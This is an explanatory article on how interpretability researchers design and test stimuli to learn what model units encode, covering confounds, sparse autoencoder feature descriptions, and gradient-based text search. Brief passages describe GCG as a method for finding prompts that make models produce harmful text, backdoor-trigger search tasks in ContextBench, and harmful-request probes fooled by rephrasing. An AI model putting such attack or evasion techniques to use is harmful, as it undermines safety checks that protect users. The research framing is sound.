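# Controlled language stimuli for finding out what parts of a language model encode

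## Why changing a text changes many variables at once

Controlled language stimuli are texts that researchers select or write so that they differ in one property and match as closely as possible in all others. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, use them to find out which properties of a word or sentence affect a reader. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, give a language model different texts (called stimuli or items), measure how some internal part responds, and try to infer which property of the texts that part encodes. This is difficult because any two texts differ in many ways at once.

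### Inside a language model

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them beforehand. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds the outputs of two steps to each list (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. All the numbers computed along the way are called activations. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers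 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers per token, so a ten-token sentence yields more than a million activations, not counting those inside the layers.

A unit is any part of the model whose response a researcher chooses to measure. The simplest is a neuron, a single number inside an MLP. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore measure directions instead. A direction is a set of weights on the numbers in the list, and a text's activation along it is the weighted sum of those numbers. Attention heads, the parallel components that make up an attention step, are also units.

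Probes and sparse autoencoders are two ways of finding directions. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labeled texts to predict a property, such as past or present tense, from the model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights are a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 such features. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

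### One swapped word

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can brighten one pixel by an invisible amount, or change a car from red to orange through a hundred intermediate shades, and measure a unit's response at each step. Images have misleading correlations too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. But a researcher who suspects this can paint out the fingers and leave nearly all of the picture unchanged.

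Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. No word lies a tenth of the way from "gun" to "spatula". One can average the model's vectors for the two words, but no text produces that average. The smallest possible change is to swap one token for another, which changes every property on which the two tokens differ.

Suppose a researcher suspects that some unit encodes weapons, and compares "The man hid the gun in the drawer" with "The man hid the spatula in the drawer". The property under test, the target variable, is whether the sentence mentions a weapon. Only one word is different. The differences that are easy to name are these:

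| Variable | "gun" | "spatula" |
|---|---|---|
| Names a weapon (target variable) | yes | no |
| Frequency in ordinary text | high | low |
| Length | 3 letters, 1 syllable | 7 letters, 3 syllables |
| Number of tokens | usually one | often two or three |
| Part of speech | noun, sometimes verb ("to gun an engine") | noun |
| Emotional tone | threatening | neutral |
| Kind of text it comes from | news, thrillers | recipes, shop listings |
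| Plausibility of hiding it | familiar | odd |
| Position of "in the drawer" | earlier | later, if "spatula" splits |
| Likely kind of drawer | desk, bedside table | kitchen |
| Likely next sentence | police, a motive | an explanation, a joke |

The last three rows concern parts of the text that nobody edited. The edit still affects them through attention. In models of this kind, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the activations for "The man hid the" are identical in the two sentences, and those from the swapped word onward can differ. Researchers often measure at the final position because it is the only one with access to the whole text, but this also means that every change listed in the table can affect the measurement.

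A more careful researcher would compare "knife" with "spoon". Both are everyday words with five letters and one syllable, both can be verbs, and most tokenizers keep both whole. This controls half the variables in the table, but the sentence about the knife still sounds more threatening and more like a thriller, and hiding a spoon is still odd. Psycholinguists have procedures for matching words on such variables, but some variables are tied to the target property, so it is hard to find a weapon that is as homely as a spoon.

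The leftover differences can have very large effects. *Indirect object identification* is a standard test in which a sentence names two people and the model has to complete it with the one who receives something. The right answer doesn't depend on what the object is, yet in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), swapping one object phrase for another changed the accuracy of GPT-2 small, a much-studied early model, by 85 percentage points. Word frequency is another common confound. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall an earlier finding that the geometry of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for single words) depended heavily on how common the words were rather than on what they meant.

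### The logic of a confound

A confound is a property that varies together with the target variable and could explain the result instead. A little algebra shows when one does damage. Bricken and colleagues approximate a list of activations as a fixed offset plus a sum of features, each multiplied by how active it is. Carry the same assumption over to properties of the text, so that a unit's activation is a constant plus a weight times each property, and compare two sets of texts, one with the target property and one without. The constant drops out, and what remains is

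**Δa ≈ w₀ + w₁Δv₁ + w₂Δv₂ + …**

Here Δa is the difference in mean activation between the sets, and w₀ is the effect of the target. For some other variable, such as length, Δv₁ is the difference between the sets' average values, and w₁ is the change in activation per unit. Every other variable adds a term of the same form.

In an invented example, the weapon sentences average 20 tokens and the kitchen sentences average 12. The unit's activation rises by 0.1 for each token in the text, and weapons have no effect on it, so w₀ is zero. The difference in means is then 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The researcher sees this difference and reports that the unit responds to weapons, when it actually responds to text length.

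Collecting more sentences does not help. Ten thousand per set would give the same 0.8 difference with a smaller margin of error, making the wrong conclusion look more certain. A difference in length can also hide a real effect. If weapons did add 0.8 and the weapon sentences were 8 tokens shorter, the two effects would cancel and the unit would seem unrelated to weapons.

Each confounding term is the product of a weight and a difference between the texts, so it vanishes if either is zero. The weights depend on the model and aren't known in advance, but researchers can choose texts that make the differences zero, which is why they use controlled stimuli. If they can't eliminate a difference, they can measure it and estimate its contribution statistically. Both methods work only for variables that someone has thought of. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses single-token target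 and distractor words wherever possible, and elsewhere includes the difference in token count as an extra variable in the regression.

The formula is only a rough approximation for some units. A unit might respond to length only in sentences about crime, or to weapons only above some threshold, and a single weight per variable describes such a unit badly. The result also depends on how a researcher reduces a unit's activations across a text to one number. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest activation at any position, partly to make the result less sensitive to length. This is better than a sum, but a longer text still has more chances to produce a high value.

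Length behaves this way in real data. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests whether a probe can recover the number of propositions in a sentence from its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the whole sentence. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes. After statistical control for length, the correlation for CPIDR, a rule-based measure from psycholinguistics, fell below zero, while the probes' correlations remained between 0.40 and 0.49. The control therefore exposed CPIDR as a bad measure and also showed that length alone did not explain the probes' results, which the raw correlations could not have shown.

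For more abstract properties, the confound is usually wording. Researchers looking for "reasoning features" compare texts that reason step by step with texts that answer directly, and pick the sparse autoencoder features whose activation differs most. But step-by-step texts also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma and colleagues took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each candidate into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active, depending on the combination. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classed each feature by its strongest effect, but even 45% would be a serious problem for this way of selecting features.

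Probes have the same weakness, because a probe can use any difference that separates the two sets of labels. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and got accuracies above 98% on new requests from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests to remove the telltale phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This is evidence against the probes and the datasets used to fit them, but the models may still have some other direction that does track harm, which a probe fitted to better-matched texts might find.

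### Responding, responding selectively, and being used

"This unit encodes weapons" can mean at least three things, and papers switch between these meanings. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fits all three. It is strongly active whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output toward or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value.

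The unit *responds* to a property if the property changes its activation, which means that w₀ in the formula is not zero. It responds *selectively* if the other weights are also close to zero. The list of other variables is endless, so selectivity is always relative to the alternatives tested. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that interpretability studies seldom measure selectivity explicitly. In their example, a model may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic or merely because the request mentions a demographic group, and only the first kind of model is likely to behave well on new requests.

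Bricken and colleagues give a good example of evidence for selectivity. They studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, a property that is easy to check by computer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. A unit can be highly selective for a property and still fail to respond to every instance of it. This feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another feature was active instead.

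The formula relates texts to activations, so it doesn't show whether the model *uses* the unit, that is, whether the unit's activation affects the output. Bricken and colleagues tested this by setting the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. More generally, a researcher has to change the activation, by deleting it or by copying in its value from another text (activation patching), and see what changes downstream. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between represented and used information one of its five principles. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a model represents a property only if it uses the information for the task at hand.

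The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses is easiest to see in a small model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. In the harder versions of the task, a probe could predict each position's nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the direction it had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about one. However, further tests suggested that the nesting directions help determine where attention goes, so deleting a direction in one place can miss its use in another.

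Stimuli mainly bear on the claims about response and selectivity, and how well they support those claims depends largely on where they come from. Researchers can *collect* them by running a large corpus through the model and keeping the passages that activate a unit most (dataset exemplars). They can *search* for them by changing an input's tokens step by step, guided by gradients, until the unit's activation is high. Or they can *build* them to a design, as psycholinguists do. Collected passages have whatever confounds the corpus contains. A search can raise the activation through any variable with a large weight, including one nobody has named. Only a design lets the researcher decide beforehand which differences between the texts should be zero, but the researcher then has to guess which differences matter.

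## Evidence from the corpus passages that activate a unit most

To work out what a unit encodes, researchers usually start by reading the passages that activate it most, called dataset exemplars, and looking for what they have in common. Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, so researchers now use language models to read most of the passages.

### From passages to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline for this. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, uses a related program. The pipeline has three steps:

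1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, highlight the active tokens and list their activations. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then writes a short description of what the passages share.
3. Give the description to a language model together with other passages, and see how well it can tell which of them activate the feature.

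For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description covered words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200.

The great advantage of exemplars is that they don't require a hypothesis beforehand. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that seems to respond to film titles containing the word "Hates", which researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for. Exemplars are also natural text, so they show how the unit behaves on the kind of input the model normally gets. Text written by a researcher or produced by a search over tokens may be unlike anything in the training data.

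The description of a unit depends on which passages the describing model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top passages tends to produce precise descriptions that don't fit the weaker activations. Sampling evenly from the whole range of activations can instead produce a description too broad to be very informative.

Weaker activations can account for much of a unit's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied an image classifier by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how much the classifier's output changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the top images alone would not have shown its response to the animals.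 Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so the proportions are probably different for them, but their top examples could also miss much of their effect.

### One neuron in four corpora

The best-known warning about exemplars is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and recounted events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The sentences from each corpus had a clear pattern, but the three patterns were unrelated.

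To find out how common this was, the researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from the three corpora above and a general sample of Wikipedia. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start, and treated each number as a neuron. Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether these were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection.

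Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random selections. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. A random direction is unlikely to represent any one thing, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a unit does.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The corpora are narrow, and each occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for a given direction come from a different region for each corpus. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentence is probably followed closely by others like it, and together they look like a pattern. Finally, people readily see patterns that aren't there, and some of the annotators found far more patterns than others.

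Some directions kept their meaning across corpora. In 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This pattern held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

Later work has moved from whole sentences to single tokens and from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which respond to fewer unrelated things. But the choice of corpus still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, were never active in their 10 million tokens of web text. With a corpus closer to the training data, only 1% were never active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result similar to the earlier one for random directions. Baseline autoencoders with randomly fixed components scored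 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

### Scoring a description

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the original scoring method in 2023. GPT-4 read a description of a neuron and predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some passages, half of them top passages and half random. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true activations *a* over all tokens:

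**r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]**

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations, and a score of 0 means they are no help.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed simpler tests, including *detection* and *fuzzing*. In detection, the scoring model gets the description and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are highlighted, and the scoring model predicts whether they fit the description. Detection is less strict in that the scoring model doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature. A description that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

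One common measure for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages that the model accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. If the model accepts 45 of 50 activating passages and rejects 40 of 50 non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

The passages in such a test can be confounded like any other stimuli. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. The program that built these tests highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating passages but only 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that only checked a passage's count of highlighted tokens against the number the program highlighted in non-activating passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language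 models that read the descriptions.

This doesn't mean that the language models were counting highlights. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of highlights, the score of the only original scoring model still available barely changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But a high score means little unless we know what a scorer could get without the description. A simple check is to give the scorer another feature's description. On passages cut from natural text at random points, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right description, and 0.013 when it read another feature's. The descriptions therefore did contain information about the features, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activations unexplained.

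### Properties that occur together

Even a fair scoring test of this kind can't separate properties that occur together in the corpus. Suppose that a unit responds to crime reports, that 90% of the crime reports in the corpus mention a weapon, and that 1% of all other passages do. Someone who reads the top passages might well describe the unit as responding to weapons. In a detection test against random passages, a scorer who applies this description would correctly accept 90% of the activating passages and reject 99% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.945. The description "crime reports" would score 1, but researchers are unlikely to look for a better description when the first one scores 0.945.

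A museum catalogue of swords, which mentions weapons but no crime, would expose the mistake, and so would a report on embezzlement, which mentions crime but no weapons. A random sample contains few such passages. With the numbers above, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 random non-activating passages mentions a weapon. A larger sample would contain more, but if two properties always occur together in the corpus, no selection of passages from it can separate them, so someone has to write a text that has one property without the other.

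*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about simulation scores. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the description "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the test reveals the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so this half-wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

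They then measured how often this happens. They sampled 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The sample came from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all the descriptions. For each sampled neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fitted the description.

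On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the text they responded to fitted. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. One described as responding to color words was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score also had almost no relationship to accuracy on the new test, with a correlation of −0.1. (The sample contained only high scores, which would weaken any correlation.)

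The error rates are weak evidence about current descriptions, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models and single neurons are harder to describe than sparse autoencoder features. But many tests still use random passages as negative examples, so the cause of the errors remains.

One remedy is to test a description on near misses, which are passages that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the unit. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose inactive sentences that are similar to active ones. They found that existing descriptions tend to be too broad, and developed a method that revises a description in several rounds and lets it have more than one component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder negative examples from passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with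 a similar direction is active. If the corpus contains a sword catalogue, both methods would be more likely than random sampling to find it.

He and colleagues test descriptions of a feature on newly written text. Their explainer, a language model, proposes several descriptions, and another model writes passages to fit each one. They then run the model under study on the passages to see whether the feature activates. Descriptions that sound right but whose passages don't activate the feature become negative examples for training the explainer. Neuronpedia described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as being about coding syntax and web development, but a passage about HTML written to fit that description had an activation of zero. The new description was about the programming language Dart, its core library and a few related terms. A passage with all of these had an activation of 135.5, well above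 the highest value on record for the feature, 80.6.

This is good evidence that the old description was too vague, but weaker evidence for every detail of the new one. The passage mentioned Dart, the library and several technical terms together, so it can't show which of them are needed to activate the feature. Removing them one at a time would show this.

### Whether a feature responds to similar text

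A unit's top passages can't show how much similar text it missed, because they include only text that activated it. A feature whose top passages are all harmful requests might respond to nearly every harmful request or only to a small fraction of them, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature to detect them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using feature descriptions, which may be wrong. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these new passages that activated it.

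Most features did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, people compared some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with its original exemplars, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the exemplars, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The imitations were therefore good by human standards, although the features may respond to something that people don't notice.

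These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features the researchers sampled from the autoencoder. The researchers left out features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They also found that autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity.

A low score may result from an autoencoder's settings rather than from the model treating the two passages differently. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* most active features at each token and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased passages and checked whether the same features stayed active. For rare features of GPT-2, the proportion that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128, while the total number of features had almost no effect.

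Allowing more active features makes them less reliable because a larger *k* lets in many features with scores close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording is enough to push their scores below those of other features. In one analysis, 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with fewer than 1% of those farthest from it. The model's own activations may have changed very little. This explanation applies to autoencoders with this kind of fixed cutoff, but Tian and colleagues also tested other kinds, so it may not explain all of their results.

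Sensitivity, like the scores above, is about what activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that exemplars can't reveal what a feature changes in the model's computation, and propose looking at the feature's connections to other components instead. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but there is no simple description of the text that activates it.

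### Inserting words into text without reasoning

A direct way to test for a confound is to add it to text that lacks the target property. Ma and colleagues inserted a few words into text that did not involve reasoning, and 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features responded.

To choose the 100 candidates, they compared 1,000 texts from a general corpus with 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning, either solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two sets divided by their pooled standard deviation.

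They inserted the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They put three at the beginning of a general text, spread them through it or replaced random words with them. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. A second Cohen's *d* compared the texts with and without the insertion, and the largest effect across the methods determined the feature's class. The table gives the thresholds and the results on the mathematics texts for the same layer of two Gemma 3 models.

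| Class | Cohen's *d* | Significance | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 63 | 23 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 9 | 6 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 18 | 16 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | | 10 | 55 |

The figures of 90% and 45% are the sums of the first three rows and include some small effects. If activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a random text with insertions had a higher activation than a random text without them only 56% of the time. Counting only the token-driven features, on which a handful of words has a large effect, the range is still 23% to 66% across the 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset in the main results.

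The result shows that these features do not respond only to reasoning. In the formula from the first section, the weight on certain words is not zero, but the weight on reasoning may not be zero either. A feature could respond to the word "wait" and respond more strongly when the surrounding text actually reconsiders a step, and this test would still classify it as token-driven. Separating the two effects would require varying the words and the reasoning independently. The comparison with unaltered text also does not show how much of the rise comes from disrupting the passage. Inserting unrelated words would be a useful control for this.

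A feature that passes the test doesn't necessarily encode reasoning either. It may respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing that three inserted tokens don't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to propose what each of 248 context-dependent features responded to and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning, which counted if it activated the feature above half of the highest value on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase that kept the meaning of a reasoning text, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

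None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. This is stronger evidence than the insertion test provides, because the features were both active on text without reasoning and inactive on text with it. However, the standard is strict, since ten rounds of deliberate searching might let Gemini find a few counterexamples even for a feature that tracks reasoning fairly well in ordinary text.

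Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favor such cues. Training penalizes a feature for being active, so in a simplified model the autoencoder drops any component of the activations that is smaller than a threshold and subtracts the threshold from the rest. If the threshold is 0.2, a word that appears in all reasoning texts might contribute a single component of size 1, which is reduced to 0.8. The reasoning itself varies from text to text. If the same total strength is spread over 100 directions, each component has a typical size of only 0.1, and nearly all are dropped. Real training is more complicated, but if the model does represent reasoning this way, a search for a single reasoning feature would fail even though the information is there.

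## Evidence from inputs found by gradient search

A corpus search can only return existing passages, but researchers can also construct an input for a unit by changing a text step by step, choosing each change to raise the unit's activation. The idea comes from work on image models, where people call it feature visualization or "dreaming".

### From pixels to tokens

To find an image that excites a unit, a researcher starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation. The gradient has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The researcher then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats this hundreds of times:

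**x ← x + η ∇a(x)**

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient and η is a small step size. The noise gradually turns into something like fur, eyes or wheels.

Text can't be changed in small steps. Gradient search can freely adjust the numbers in a token's embedding, but the result usually matches no real token. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that replacing it with the nearest real token can bring the activation back down.

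The usual workaround is to describe the choice of token in numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token becomes a "one-hot" vector of 50,000 numbers, all of them 0 except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the token's own embedding, so the model computes exactly what it did before. But the activation is now a function of 50,000 numbers at each position, and each of them has a gradient. Swapping token i for token j changes one of these numbers from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated effect on the activation is

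**Δa ≈ gⱼ − gᵢ**

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for the two tokens at that position. A 12-token text has about 600,000 possible single swaps. Testing them all would take 600,000 runs of the model, whereas one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every one of them.

The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes the activation keeps changing at its current rate from one token to the other. This assumption is reasonable for slightly brightening a pixel, but much less so for replacing a word. Search algorithms therefore use the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then run the model on the resulting texts to get their exact activations. For example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that make models produce harmful text, tests a batch of random swaps from the shortlist, keeps the best text and repeats the process.

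Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked how well gradient estimates predict the effect of token swaps on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. They drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the highest estimates and recorded which ones raised the activation. Increases were almost as common near the bottom of this list as near the top, although the largest ones were concentrated at the top. The gradient also tended to underestimate the effect of punctuation and formatting tokens, so a search that relies on it could miss a unit's response to a bracket or a line break.

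### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favors readable text. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text and called the resulting algorithm Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It looks for a text t that maximizes

**L(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t)**

where f(t) is the unit's activation and C(t) is the text's cross-entropy, the average surprisal of its tokens according to a language model. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. If λ is 2, a text with one more unit of cross-entropy needs two more units of activation to score equally well.

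The best value of λ differs from unit to unit, so the algorithm uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens each.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of L for every token at every position, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by replacing one token with a random choice from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
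4. Run the model on all the candidates. For each value of λ, keep the candidate with the highest L, even if the same one wins several times.
5. Go back to step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, drop all the texts except one and continue from there, since the search often gets stuck at a text that no single swap improves.

The texts EPO keeps form a Pareto frontier, which means that for each one, the search found no other text that was both more fluent and more activating. A researcher can read them in order of fluency, from plain English to gibberish. One run took about 200 seconds on a single GPU. Scanning a large corpus takes far more compute, but one scan covers thousands of units, so EPO uses less compute only when a researcher is interested in a few units.

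### The "for example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open model. At activations above 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases that introduce an example. These are some of the texts they found:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
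| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| following column: Thedate*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text corpus, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the first three texts are about as predictable as ordinary text and the last two are far outside its range.

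The search revealed responses that someone reading exemplars would probably miss. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo", and it responds strongly to combinations like "ie example, if", which hardly anyone would write. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the results.

They also compared the texts with the 64 passages that most activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages, and higher still when the text could be less fluent. But a single run is unreliable, because the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs. A researcher whose only run had ended at 2.4 would not have learned that the neuron is related to examples.

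EPO's advantage over a corpus was smaller for random directions. Thompson and colleagues took 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached the highest values when gibberish was allowed, but the corpus passages did slightly better when they counted only texts with a cross-entropy below 6. Because EPO also succeeds on random directions, finding a text that strongly activates a direction is no evidence that the direction represents anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem with exemplars.

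### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests such methods on a larger scale, with 715 tasks of three kinds. In 205 tasks, the goal is to activate a sparse autoencoder feature. In 500, it is to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model expects a different word at the end. In the other ten, it is to find the trigger of a backdoored model, which has been trained to misbehave when that trigger appears in the text.

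They also developed two variants of EPO to address a weakness of swapping one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone usually produces nonsense, so the search can't get from one such word to another. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts to write new versions, which then compete with the rest. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and a random selection of the others. A model that can fill gaps using the context on both sides then rewrites the remaining tokens.

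The table gives results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B. Activations are given as multiples of the highest activation among the feature's corpus examples, and only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 are included. When GPT-4o was used alone, it was given the feature's exemplars and Neuronpedia description.

| Method | Average activation | Features on which it beat the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
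| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
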